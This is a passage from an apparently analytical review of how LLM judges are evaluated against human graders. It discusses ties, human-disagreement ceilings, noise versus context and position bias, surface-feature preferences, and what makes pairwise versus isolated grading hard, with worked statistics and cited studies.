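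Ties can also make isolated scoring look too good. If a judge gives all the answers to an item the same score, the within-item correlation is undefined, and researchers usually drop the item from the average. Deutsch and colleagues rounded a metric's decimal scores into a few bins. Translations of similar quality then tied, so many difficult sentences dropped out of the average. The metric's correlation rose substantially, even though rounding had only removed information. In the worked example, all three of the isolated judge's items would drop out, so there would be no correlations to average.

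To avoid both problems, Deutsch and colleagues recommend pairwise accuracy that counts a matched tie as correct. They add a step called tie calibration for graders that rarely tie. It treats two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold, which is chosen to give the highest accuracy. This would suit the tournament's averaged translation grades.

### Human disagreement as a limit

Human graders disagree with each other, which limits how closely any judge can agree with them. Suppose each person's score is a shared opinion plus an independent error of the same typical size. If two people's scores correlate at *R*, a judge whose scores matched the shared opinion exactly would correlate with either person at √*R*, so a judge can agree with a person more closely than another person does. The typical correlation of 0.48 between two translation annotators, from the previous section,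 implies a ceiling of about 0.69.

Averaging several people's scores raises the ceiling on how well a judge can correlate with them. For ratings of summary coherence, *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) estimates a correlation of 0.56 between two single experts, which puts the ceiling at 0.75 against one expert and 0.89 against the average of three.

The ceiling can be much lower within items than for pooled scores. If the human scores in the worked example were the answers' true quality, and human graders added independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, a perfect judge would still have a pooled correlation of about 0.93. But the answers to one item differ by only 10 points, so the errors would often reverse their order, and the correlation between score differences within pairs would be only about 0.58. A low within-item correlation may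 therefore reflect errors in the human scores as much as errors by the judge.

Errors in the human scores are unlikely to have caused the tournament's drop on translation, because both formats were compared with the same scores. Independent errors in those scores shrink both correlations by the same factor, so they can hide a difference between the formats but can't create one except by chance.

The choice of human graders can matter more than their error. Narayanan used 1,600 news summaries rated by panels of three experts and five crowdworkers. The same LLM judge correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers, depending on which quality of the summaries was being rated. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at more than 0.6 with the average of the others, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. The experts agreed with the crowdworkers no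 better than the judge did.

The system that wrote a summary explained 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% in the crowdworkers' ratings, no more than would be expected by chance. The crowdworkers' ratings did vary with the source article. A grading format that made a judge better at distinguishing between systems could therefore raise its agreement with the experts without affecting its agreement with the crowdworkers. This comparison covers one dataset, and only the experts saw each other's scores before a second round of rating.

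Comparing a judge with the median of several people's ratings can also make it look better than humans, because a median is less noisy than one person's rating. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined ratings of commit messages, the notes programmers write to describe a change to their code. It included an analysis of the 200 messages where six raters disagreed most about how well the message explained the reason for the change. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4's agreement with the raters' median was 0.63, while the raters' agreement with each other was 0.40. Comparing each rater with the median of the other five raised the human figure to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was not statistically significant.

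Newer judges have not reached this human level either. Over all 400 messages, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.60 and 0.64 on the same criterion, compared with 0.78 for a single human rater against the rest of the panel. A better grading format could still help strong judges, at least on this task.

Looking only at items on which people disagree also makes a judge look misleadingly good compared with human raters. When three people rated how adequately short summaries described a piece of code, GPT-4-turbo seemed to agree with the panel better than humans did on the summaries that all three had scored differently. He et al. then put one of the human raters in the judge's place and used the other two to decide which summaries were contested. That rater also seemed to beat the others, by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python, compared with leads of 0.26 and 0.30 for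 GPT-4-turbo on the same summaries. Selecting items because two people disagree on them guarantees that those two will agree poorly there. The same effect will occur whenever human disagreement is used to identify difficult items, unless one group of people selects the items and another grades them.

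## Whether other answers add noise or shift scores

Seeing other translations may have made the 70B judge's scores noisier, as Sandan and colleagues suggest, or shifted them in a consistent direction. The remedy depends on which happened, because averaging more scores reduces noise but does not remove a consistent shift.

*Noise* is variation in scores that has nothing to do with quality and no consistent direction. *Context bias* is a consistent shift in an answer's score that comes from which other answers the judge sees, or in what order. A simple model of a side-by-side score has four parts:

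score = quality as the judge sees it + effect of position + effect of the other answer + noise

Suppose a judge gives a translation 74 when scoring it alone. In three runs beside a poor translation, the judge gives it 84, 86 and 85, and in three runs beside an excellent one, 64, 66 and 65. The differences of a point or two between runs are noise. The 20-point gap between the two sets of scores is context bias, and running the same comparisons a thousand times wouldn't shrink it.

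| Check | What changes | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Nothing except the run | Noise |
| Swapped order | Which answer comes first | Context bias from position |
| Changed opponents | The other answer | Context bias from the other answer |

The last two checks need repeated runs as a baseline, because a judge that picked winners by tossing a coin would change its verdict after half of all swaps without favouring either position.

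### The tournament's early and late rounds

The evidence that other answers add noise comes from grouping answers by when they left the tournament. The table gives the correlations with human scores that Sandan and colleagues report for the debiased version.

| Material | Judge | Lost in the first round | Survived the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam answers | 1B | 0.322 | 0.443 |
| Exam answers | 3B | 0.540 | 0.569 |
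| Exam answers | 70B | 0.580 | 0.678 |
| Translations | 1B | 0.084 | 0.088 |
| Translations | 3B | 0.292 | 0.201 |
| Translations | 70B | 0.317 | 0.158 |

They conclude that further comparisons make exam grades more accurate but add noise to translation grades. Each group had roughly a thousand translations, so the 70B judge's gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

But noise alone should produce the opposite pattern, with more reliable grades for the surviving translations. With debiasing, a translation that loses its first match has two scores, and one that loses its third has six. Averaging two scores cuts independent errors to 71% of their original size, and averaging six cuts them to 41%.

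The noise would also have to be very large. Adding independent noise to a set of scores divides their correlation with human scores by √(1 + *v*), where *v* is the variance of the noise relative to the variance of the original scores. On the printed figures, a fall from 0.397 to 0.268 requires a *v* of about 1.2. Even after averaging, the noise added to the tournament grades would need a larger variance than the isolated scores themselves, which is hard to believe for a judge running at a temperature of 0.1.

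### Range restriction and stronger opponents

A group of answers can show a lower correlation just because its scores lie closer together, an effect called range restriction. If a judge's scores correlate with human scores at 0.40, they account for 0.40² = 0.16 of the variance in the human scores and leave 0.84 unexplained. In a group of translations whose judge scores have only 0.6 of the original standard deviation, the explained part shrinks to 0.16 × 0.6² = 0.058, while the unexplained part stays at 0.84. The correlation in this group is √(0.058/0.898), or about 0.25, although the judge has added no noise.

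This explains the table only if the survivors' scores are closer together than the losers' scores, which depends on how the scores are distributed. If scores follow a symmetric bell curve, the winners and losers of random pairs have the same spread. But translation scores may well bunch near the top, since expert annotators often find no errors. Suppose four matches end 95–90, 94–60, 96–85 and 92–40. The winners' scores span 4 points, while the losers' scores span 50.

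Range restriction alone could lower the 70B judge's correlation from 0.317 to 0.158 if the spread of the survivors' scores were about 0.48 times that of the losers'. This is possible, since the ratio would be 0.45 if scores trailed off exponentially below the maximum. However, the tournament selects within sentences and does little to narrow the differences between sentences, which pushes the ratio towards 1. Sandan and colleagues don't report the spread of scores in either group, so range restriction could explain most of the gap or very little of it.

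Survivors also meet stronger opponents. If context bias lowers an answer's score when its opponent is strong, the best translations lose points in the later rounds and their grades move closer to those of weaker translations. The later matches are probably closer too, so the judge has to detect smaller differences.

The exam results are the best evidence against both explanations. Surviving exam answers are also a selected group and also meet stronger opponents, yet the 70B judge agreed with lecturers better on them, so selection and strong opponents don't always lower agreement. They could still lower it on translations, because exam scores are distributed differently. Even the best model fell well short of full marks on the exams, so good answers had more room to differ. Exam questions also carry different numbers of points, which keeps the survivors' raw scores apart.

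Sandan and colleagues could settle much of this with data they already have. Their judge also scored every translation alone, so they could calculate the correlation of those isolated scores for the same two groups. If that correlation is also much lower among the survivors, the later matches didn't cause most of the gap.

### How much verdicts vary between runs

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times at a temperature of 1, and score each answer alone 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The pairs were deliberately close, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4.

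On average, 13.6% of a pair's verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair, but this share varied widely. GPT-4o-mini was unanimous on 8 pairs and GPT-4.1-mini on 10, while each judge had 8 pairs with more than 20% of verdicts in the minority. On those pairs, two separate runs disagree even more often than the minority share. If a judge splits 80–20 between two answers, for example, two runs disagree 32% of the time.

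Not all of these flips are noise, because Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers, and a judge that always preferred the first answer would also split its verdicts about evenly. Setting the temperature to 0 removes most random variation but should leave a preference for one position intact. It cut GPT-4o-mini's flips from 13.3% to 2.8% and GPT-4.1-mini's from 13.9% to 7.9%. If those trials still varied the order, most of GPT-4o-mini's flips had been noise. These results also suggest that a judge running at a temperature of 0.1, as in the tournament, would be fairly repeatable.

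The judges often clearly favoured one answer in comparison, even though the two answers' average scores in isolation differed by only 0.19 points (GPT-4o-mini) or 0.36 points (GPT-4.1-mini). Yagubyan takes this to mean that choosing a winner amplifies differences in quality that don't exist, but the data don't establish that. One isolated score had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so the difference between two averages of 50 scores has a standard error of about 0.12. A gap of 0.36 could therefore be small but real, and a judge that picks the slightly better answer every time would then be right. These pairs have no human grades, so we can't tell whether the differences in quality are real.

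Isolated scoring was also noisy, with variation between runs on the same question making up 44.7% of the variance in scores. Noise could therefore explain a disadvantage for comparison only if comparison were noisier than isolated scoring.

Random flips also matter less between answers of nearly equal quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that cause most of the measured inconsistency are often the ones that matter least for recovering a human ranking. These flips matter more in a knockout tournament, because even a nearly random result decides which answer gets further matches.

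### Swapping the order

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges compare 1,200 pairs in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, GPT-OSS-120b chose the same position both times in 24% of pairs and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 53%. These rates alone don't separate noise from bias, since a judge choosing at random would pick the same position both times in 50% of pairs.

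The direction of the choices distinguishes noise from a shift. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted the cases in which a judge's verdict on two summaries changed with their order. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such cases. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. Random choices would have split about evenly between the two positions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 cases, with 68 for the second position and 38 for the first.

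Position bias varies just as widely among other judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-bench and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The distance was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B. The strongest models generally did best, but GPT-5.4 was still above the researchers' target of 0.05. A judge with a distance near zero has no overall lean toward either position, but its verdicts could still flip often when the answers are swapped, as long as they flip equally in both directions.

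Scoring each pair in both orders cancels a fixed bonus for one position. If the first answer always gets 6 extra points, each answer gets them once, and both averages rise by 3. When the judge picks a winner instead of giving scores, opposite verdicts from the two orders usually count as a tie. That removes the bias but doesn't show which answer is better.

In the tournament, using both orders recovered only about a quarter of the 70B judge's drop on translation, and some of that recovery may come from averaging twice as many scores.

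### Changing the other answers

The most direct way to test whether one answer affects the judgment of others is to replace it and keep the others fixed. In an appendix, Tripathi and colleagues had Llama 3 models rank three answers to a prompt, then replaced one of them and asked again, with the other two unchanged and presented in the same order. When the replaced answer came last, the ranking of the other two reversed in 7.1% of cases for the 70B model and 10.5% for the 8B model. When it came first, the figures were 13.5% and 17.0%.

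They didn't report how often the ranking reverses when nothing changes, so some of these reversals may be noise. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) includes that baseline in its test of Jev, a model that picks a label for a text from a list of options. The researchers added one option and compared the shift with the variation between identical calls. Every kind of added option shifted the odds between the right label and its closest rival. An option similar to the rival mostly took probability from it, which made the right label more likely. Choosing labels is a different task from grading answers, but researchers could use the same design to test tournament matches.

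The choice of opponent can also affect which answer wins without changing any scores, if the judge's preferences are circular. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the winner of a knockout between the three depends on which two are compared first. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found judges with such preferences. Rankings made by comparing every model with one baseline model therefore depended on which baseline was used. In Tripathi and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 70B's preferences were circular in 7.6% of cases.

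*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) reports the largest test of whether surrounding answers affect a rating. A model answered a factual question, read statements from six invented people, and answered again. The six people all gave the right answer, all gave the same wrong one, or split evenly. Judges then rated the same second answer twice for truthfulness, from 1 to 5, once without the six statements and once with them. The judges whose settings the researchers report ran at a temperature of 0.

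Visible statements shifted the judges' ratings in opposite directions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, right statements multiplied Mistral-7B's odds of giving a higher rating by about 1.9 in the researchers' statistical model, and wrong ones cut those odds roughly in half. The effect was reversed for Gemma-2-9B, with right statements multiplying the odds by about 0.7 and wrong ones by 1.4. Ratings from Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini shifted in the same direction as Gemma's, but less strongly. Qwen2.5-7B's ratings barely changed on TruthfulQA but shifted in the same direction as Mistral's on two other question sets.

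For each question set, each of the four open models gave 36,000 ratings with the statements visible, so random variation can't explain why scores shifted in opposite directions. The shifts are clear evidence of context bias. Because their directions differ, no single correction would suit every judge, or even the same judge on every task.

The experiment's prompt presents the statements as other people's views, so the judge may respond to apparent consensus. In side-by-side tournament scoring, the judge instead reads one rival answer that it also has to grade. Guerra and colleagues' model assumes that right and wrong statements have equal and opposite effects and that an even split has none, so these figures would not show whether the judge became stricter whenever any statements were visible.

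### Surface features

If a judge prefers confident or wordy answers, comparing answers can give that preference more influence over the result. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Comparative Trap*, using ordinary pairs from MT-bench and 319 adversarial pairs in which one answer followed the instruction and the other looked better but didn't. The table shows how often each judge matched the human preference.

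| Judge | Adversarial, isolated scoring | Adversarial, pairwise choice | MT-bench, isolated scoring | MT-bench, pairwise choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Noise pulls accuracy on a choice between two answers towards 50%, so the judge that scored 36.1% must have consistently favoured the wrong answers. Comparing answers lowered accuracy much less for better judges, by about 2 points for GPT-4o.

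On ordinary pairs, comparison did better, but the size of the gain is misleading because the isolated scores on MT-bench were whole numbers, which often tie. On 358 other ordinary pairs, Jeong and colleagues calculated finer scores from the probability of each possible score, and GPT-4o's gain from comparing was then 3.6 points instead of 17.

In a sample of 100 mistaken verdicts with written explanations, 64 of the explanations correctly described the weakness of the worse answer, but the judge chose that answer anyway. Jeong and colleagues then had judges analyse each answer separately before comparing the two. On the adversarial pairs, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 36.1% to 54.2% and GPT-4o mini's from 68.0% to 78.1%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. For the weaker judges, at least part of the harm therefore came from analysing the two answers together.

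Judging each pair in both orders doesn't solve this problem. Tripathi and colleagues combined the verdicts from both orders, and the results still changed often after stylistic rewrites. The larger model was no more stable, as Llama 3.3 70B flipped in 37.8% of pairwise cases and the 3B Llama in 32.8%. Some of these flips may not be mistakes, since a rewrite might improve an answer. But in a separate test, where software checked whether the answers followed formatting instructions, making the worse answer more assertive sharply reduced accuracy in pairwise choice and hardly affected isolated scoring.

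Newer judges have similar weaknesses. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) compared pairs of answers with the same content, where one answer had what looked like citations. On questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time. In another set, where the answer with citations was worse, GPT-5.5 chose it 50.5% of the time, and prompts warning against this preference cut the figure to 0%. Changing the prompt can therefore remove a bias that would persist across repeated runs.

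### When one good answer becomes the standard

A correct second answer can also mislead a judge. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash check news summaries for errors. Human annotators had marked 320 of the test sentences as wrong and 312 as correct. The judge wrongly faulted 31% of the correct sentences when it had only the original article for comparison, and 70% when it also had a correct summary written by a person.

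With the added summary, the judge found more of the real errors (93% instead of 84%), but overall it became much worse at telling correct sentences from wrong ones. The average of its accuracy on correct sentences and its accuracy on wrong ones fell from 0.769 to 0.618. Two further runs with the summary gave 0.619 and 0.627, so the fall was not just noise.

Kumar and colleagues attribute this to news articles having many acceptable summaries, which include different facts. If the judge treats one summary as the standard, a true sentence missing from that summary looks unsupported. Results on questions with a single right answer fit this explanation, since adding that answer to the background material raised the same measure by 0.051, from 0.852.

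Translation is similar to summarisation here, because a sentence usually has several good translations. A judge that takes one as the standard may mark down another for a harmless difference in wording. This could plausibly explain why the tournament lowered agreement, but the summary experiment doesn't test it directly, because its prompts supplied the second text as a reference that the judge didn't have to grade. That experiment's result also comes from one judge and one dataset.

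### What averaging can remove

The table shows what happens to each effect as more scores go into an answer's average.

| Effect | More runs of the same match | Both orders | More opponents, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Shrinks | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Fixed bonus for one position | Stays | Cancels | Stays, unless the order varies too |
| Shift from a particular opponent | Stays | Stays | Shrinks |
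| Preference for surface features | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Faulting acceptable differences | Stays | Stays | Stays if the other opponents differ too |

The shift from a particular opponent is the hardest to classify. It is a consistent bias when the opponent is fixed. Across many sentences with different opponents, though, it raises the scores of some translations and lowers others, so the pooled scores scatter much as they would with noise. Sandan and colleagues could be right about noise in this loose sense, but repeating the same matches would reproduce the scatter, and only using different opponents would reduce it.

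A knockout tournament averages out these shifts poorly, because about half the answers meet only one opponent and the rest go on to meet opponents that have already won. Comparing every answer with every other one gives all the answers to an item nearly the same opponents, which makes their ranking fairer. Scores still aren't comparable between items, because an answer may score lower among strong answers than an equally good answer does among weak ones.

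Each judge also applies its own standards in every run. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, found that scores for the same output varied two to four times as much between three judges as between ten runs of one judge. Running every translation match ten times would therefore make the tournament's grades more repeatable but might not bring them closer to the human scores.

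## What makes a grading task hard

When the 70B judge scored alone, its scores correlated less with human scores on translations (0.397) than on exam questions (0.615). This casts doubt on the explanation that Sandan and colleagues suggest, which assumes that translations are simple to grade. Even if inconsistent human scores limit any judge to a correlation of about 0.69 on these translations, the 70B judge reached less than 60% of that limit, which is low for a simple task.

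A grading task can be hard in at least five ways, and each suggests something different about comparative context.

| What makes grading hard | Expected effect of seeing other answers |
|---|---|
| The item is hard to answer | None by itself, because grading is a different task from answering |
| The judge could not answer the item itself | Helps if the other answers contain what the judge is missing, and harms if they contain a convincing mistake |
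| The answers are close in quality | Helps the judge notice small differences, but gives position and style more influence |
| Human graders disagree | Lower agreement in every format, with no reason to prefer one |
| Many different answers are acceptable | Harms if the judge treats one answer as the standard or picks a winner between equals |

An item can be hard to answer without being hard to judge, and the reverse. If one model proves a difficult theorem and four others write obvious nonsense, the best answer is easy to pick even though the question is hard. A short greeting is easy to translate, but choosing the better of two correct translations may be nearly impossible.

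### Questions that are hard to answer

Lecturers labelled 51 of the 154 questions in the exam dataset easy, 71 medium and 32 hard. Sandan and colleagues found that the tournament markedly raised agreement with lecturers on the easy questions, where their judges had done worse than on the hard ones when they scored each answer on its own. This doesn't fit the idea that comparison helps most where grading is complex, which would mean the largest gains on the hard questions.

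They attribute this to the judge's lack of course knowledge. An easy question might ask for a definition from a lecture that students have memorised but the judge has never seen. Other answers could then show the judge roughly what a good answer looks like.

But the other answers came from models that lacked the course material too. Dinh and colleagues found that the two best of these models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4V, scored lower on easy questions than on hard ones, so their answers were a poor source of the missing knowledge. The correct answer should have been a better source, but showing it to the 70B judge in Sandan's thesis lowered the judge's agreement. In Dinh and colleagues' tests on questions without images, it raised Llama 3 70B's correlation with lecturers from 0.452 to 0.603 and GPT-4V's from 0.607 to 0.696. Missing knowledge may well limit some judges, but the tournament doesn't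 show that rival answers supply it.

The lecturers' difficulty labels also don't reliably predict how hard the answers are to grade. In Dinh and colleagues' results, correlations fell from easy to hard questions for Llama 3 70B (0.602 to 0.496) and Mixtral (0.374 to 0.224), but rose for GPT-4V (0.628 to 0.732).

Seeing other answers may instead have helped on easy questions because the answers to them were closer in quality, and so harder to tell apart without a comparison. Relative to the student average, the strongest models were furthest ahead on hard questions and the weaker ones were generally furthest behind, so answers to hard questions probably differed more in quality. Nobody has tested this explanation, but the spread of the lecturers' grades on each question would show whether it is plausible.

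### Questions the judge cannot answer

Krumdick and colleagues tested whether judges are reliable only when they know the answer. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with clear right answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-bench with corrected references. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each answer right or wrong.

Five of the models then served as judges. They either marked a single answer right or wrong, or tried to pick the right answer from a pair with one right and one wrong. People had also marked the judges' own answers, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from the rest. The table shows the judges' agreement with the human verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa, when the prompt included no reference answer.

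| Judge | Isolated, judge knew the answer | Isolated, judge didn't | Pairwise, judge knew the answer | Pairwise, judge didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | −0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

Agreement was lower in every case where the judge had got the question wrong, usually by a lot. Giving the judge a correct reference answer written by a person recovered most of the lost agreement. On the questions GPT-4o had got wrong, the reference raised its agreement from 0.16 to 0.81 in isolated grading and from 0.30 to 0.83 in pairwise choice. This is good evidence that the judges struggled mainly because they lacked knowledge, not because those questions were awkward to grade in some other way.

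Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, found a similar gap in isolated grading but showed that it can be misleading. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 88.8% as a judge on questions it had answered correctly and 32.7% on the others. F1 is high when most of the answers a judge accepts are right and it accepts most of the right answers. A judge that accepts every answer has an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the share of answers that are right. It would therefore show nearly the same gap, 89% against 33%, if 80% of the answers were right in the first group and 20% in the second.

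A judge with no skill could therefore produce almost the same gap if models tend to get the same questions wrong. All eleven judges did lean towards accepting answers. Once Lin and colleagues accounted for whether the judged answer was right, they found only a weak link between answering a question correctly and judging answers to it correctly. This objection doesn't apply to Krumdick and colleagues' pairwise results, because every pair contained exactly one right answer.

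Krumdick and colleagues warn against comparing their two formats directly, since a pair with one right and one wrong answer can be easy to judge. But we can still compare the pairwise advantage on questions the judge could and couldn't answer. If a second answer supplied missing knowledge, the advantage should be larger on the questions the judge couldn't answer. Averaged over the five judges, it was 0.22 on questions they had answered correctly and only 0.07 on the others. Llama 3.3 70B was the one exception. The individual figures have wide margins of error, but they don't suggest that seeing a second answer makes up for not knowing the right one.

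### Answers close in quality

Researchers can vary the difficulty of grading without changing the question, because two answers to the same question can be far apart or nearly equal in quality. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with 650 questions. Each question had one set of six answers from models of clearly different ability, from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to Llama 3.2 1B, and another set of six all from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

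Thirteen judges compared every pair in both orders. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of pairs with conflicting verdicts rose from 7.2% in the mixed set to 25.0% in the single-model set. For GPT-5-Chat, it rose from 14.3% to 43.6%. On a sample of 50 questions, where different people judged the two orders, conflicts between human verdicts also rose, from 14.5% to 33.2%.

The choice of format also mattered more when the answers were close. GPT-5-Chat's isolated scores and its pairwise choices gave the same result for 77.7% of the mixed pairs but only 41.5% of the close ones. The test had no human verdicts to check against, so it can't show which format was right.

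In Landesberg's test, the judge's pairwise accuracy rose from 66.3% when the two answers were closest in quality to 94.1% when they were furthest apart. Even the lowest figure is clearly better than guessing, though the reference scores probably came from an LLM.

Mistakes on close pairs matter more for some uses of a judge than for others. *Pair Difficulty Matters* uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives texts A and B strengths *a* and *b* and sets the chance that A beats B at 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)). A text that is 0.2 stronger should win 55% of the time, and one that is 3 stronger should win 95% of the time. A wrong verdict is therefore unsurprising in the first case but strong evidence of a bad judge in the second.

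One test of this used six judges and two sets of 200 texts that people had rated. One set was school reading passages, which teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and the other was student essays. On the passages, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after a swap in 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the furthest quarter. Gemma 3 4B did so in only 9% and 46%. Yet the ranking built from Gemma's verdicts correlated with the human ranking at 0.676, almost the same as the 0.691 for GPT-5.4-nano, which was far more consistent.

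Across all twelve combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on the furthest pairs predicted ranking accuracy well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, while consistency on the closest pairs predicted it only weakly, at 0.25. The evidence is limited to twelve data points and two education datasets, but it suggests that a judge can be unreliable on close pairs and still produce a decent overall ranking. Such a judge would be much less useful for picking the best of several strong answers.

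But comparison doesn't always help on closer pairs. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová et al., 2026) used CANDOR, a collection of recorded conversations between strangers, each at least 25 minutes long. Each conversation had a success score from 0 to 1, based on the speakers' survey answers. Models judged which of two conversations was more successful, either by scoring each alone or by choosing between them.

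The clear-cut pairs matched each of the 91 most successful conversations with each of the 35 least successful. The general test had 1,000 pairs of conversations, drawn from the whole collection, with scores that differed by more than 0.1. The table shows accuracy for several judges, each with its best prompt.

| Judge | Clear-cut, isolated | Clear-cut, pairwise | General, isolated | General, pairwise |
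|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the longer transcript | 83.2% | 83.2% | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, transcript | 90.3% | 91.0% | 62.8% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, transcript | 71.4% | 80.0% | 59.8% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, audio | 86.6% | 76.6% | 62.1% | 59.3% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, audio | 93.6% | 50.0% | 66.3% | 50.0% |

On the clear-cut pairs, isolated scoring matched the best pairwise result. On the general pairs, neither format reached 70%, and the best pairwise judge beat always picking the longer transcript by only a few points. Phi-4 did badly at pairwise choice because it picked whichever conversation came first about 90% of the time.

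Comparison gave Qwen3.5-27B a gain of only 2 points on the general pairs, which could easily be chance with 1,000 pairs. If closeness alone made comparison useful, the gain should have been noticeable. It was probably small because the speakers' own feelings determined the success scores, and a transcript or recording reveals those feelings only partly. Showing the judge a second conversation doesn't supply the missing information. The pairs are also an imperfect test of comparative context because they consist of two separate conversations rather than two answers to the same item.

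### When people disagree or see no difference

Disagreement between human graders limits how well any judge can score, and it can also be a sign that an item is difficult. In *FiRE*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three people compare pairs of translations from English and Russian into Chinese, with about 1,600 pairs for each source language. They called a pair easy if all three people gave the same verdict and hard if only two did. Seven LLM judges then compared the same translations.

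When most of the panel preferred one of two English–Chinese translations, the judges matched that preference less often on hard pairs. Their average agreement fell from 57.6% to 43.4% on faithfulness to the source and from 68.2% to 56.6% on fluency. Part of this drop comes from choosing hard pairs by the panel's disagreement, because when the panel splits, even its own members match the majority only two times in three on average.

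Contested pairs did not consistently make the judges more sensitive to order. On faithfulness, GPT-4o kept its verdict after a swap in 56.7% of easy pairs and 62.7% of hard ones. On fluency, the figures were 78.3% and 51.1%. The percentages imply a sample of only about 200 pairs, of which 59 were hard on faithfulness, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. But Feng and colleagues found that every judge gave more conflicting verdicts on close answers, and the contrast suggests that human disagreement is not the same as closeness in quality. People can disagree because two translations are almost equal, or because one is more accurate and the other reads better. *Pair Difficulty Matters* also cautions that nobody has systematically studied how closely disagreement corresponds to the gap in quality.

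The experiment can't show whether contested pairs require comparison, because all seven judges compared translations and none scored them individually on the easy and hard subsets.

The same data show that LLM judges can struggle when several different translations are acceptable. People rated 38% of the English–Chinese pairs equally fluent, but GPT-4o agreed in only 2.2% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 6.3%, even though the prompt allowed both judges to call the translations equal. Where people preferred one translation, GPT-4o matched their choice in 66.6% of cases. Its agreement with people on fluency across all pairs was therefore about 42%.

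The judges declared ties more often on faithfulness. GPT-4o did so in 36.5% of the pairs that people had tied, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 74.5%. How often a judge picks a winner where people saw a tie therefore depends on the judge and the criterion as well as on the translations.

Comparing answers can work well even when a question has many acceptable answers. Legal questions often allow several lines of argument, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, describes a study in which lawyers assessed answers written at different levels of quality. The lawyers recovered the order of the levels almost perfectly when they compared answers in pairs, but barely recovered it when they scored answers against a rubric (a list of grading criteria). GPT-5.4 also came closer to the lawyers' ordering when it compared answers than when it used the rubric. Those answers differed in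 quality as well as in approach. When two translations are equally fluent and differ only in wording, a judge that picks a winner has to base its choice on something irrelevant.

### Difficulty as a gap the judge can detect

The definition of difficulty that best fits these results is the gap in quality between the answers compared with the size of the judge's errors when it grades them alone. Suppose those errors are independent, follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of *s*. The chance that the judge puts two answers in the right order is then

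Φ(gap / (*s*√2))

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations above its mean. With errors of 8 points, a judge orders two answers correctly 96% of the time if they are 20 points apart, but only 67% of the time if they are 5 points apart. A better judge with errors of 2 points gets the 5-point gap right 96% of the time. The same pair is hard for one judge and easy for the other.

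This definition explains why a judge that lacks the relevant knowledge struggles even with answers that are far apart in quality, and why a hard exam question can produce answers that are easy to rank. It also leads to a different prediction from Sandan and colleagues'. When the gap is large, a capable judge should do about equally well in either format, as Qwen3.5-27B did on the clear-cut conversations, because comparison adds little and a rival answer is unlikely to change the result.

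Comparing answers can help or hurt a judge most when the answers are close in quality. If they are equally good, comparison can only lead the judge to see a difference that isn't there. Translations of the same sentence are often this close: expert annotators in the WMT 2022 data rated about half of the pairs as ties. The translation task was probably hard for the 70B judge, so the drop in its agreement is not evidence that comparison hurts on easy tasks.

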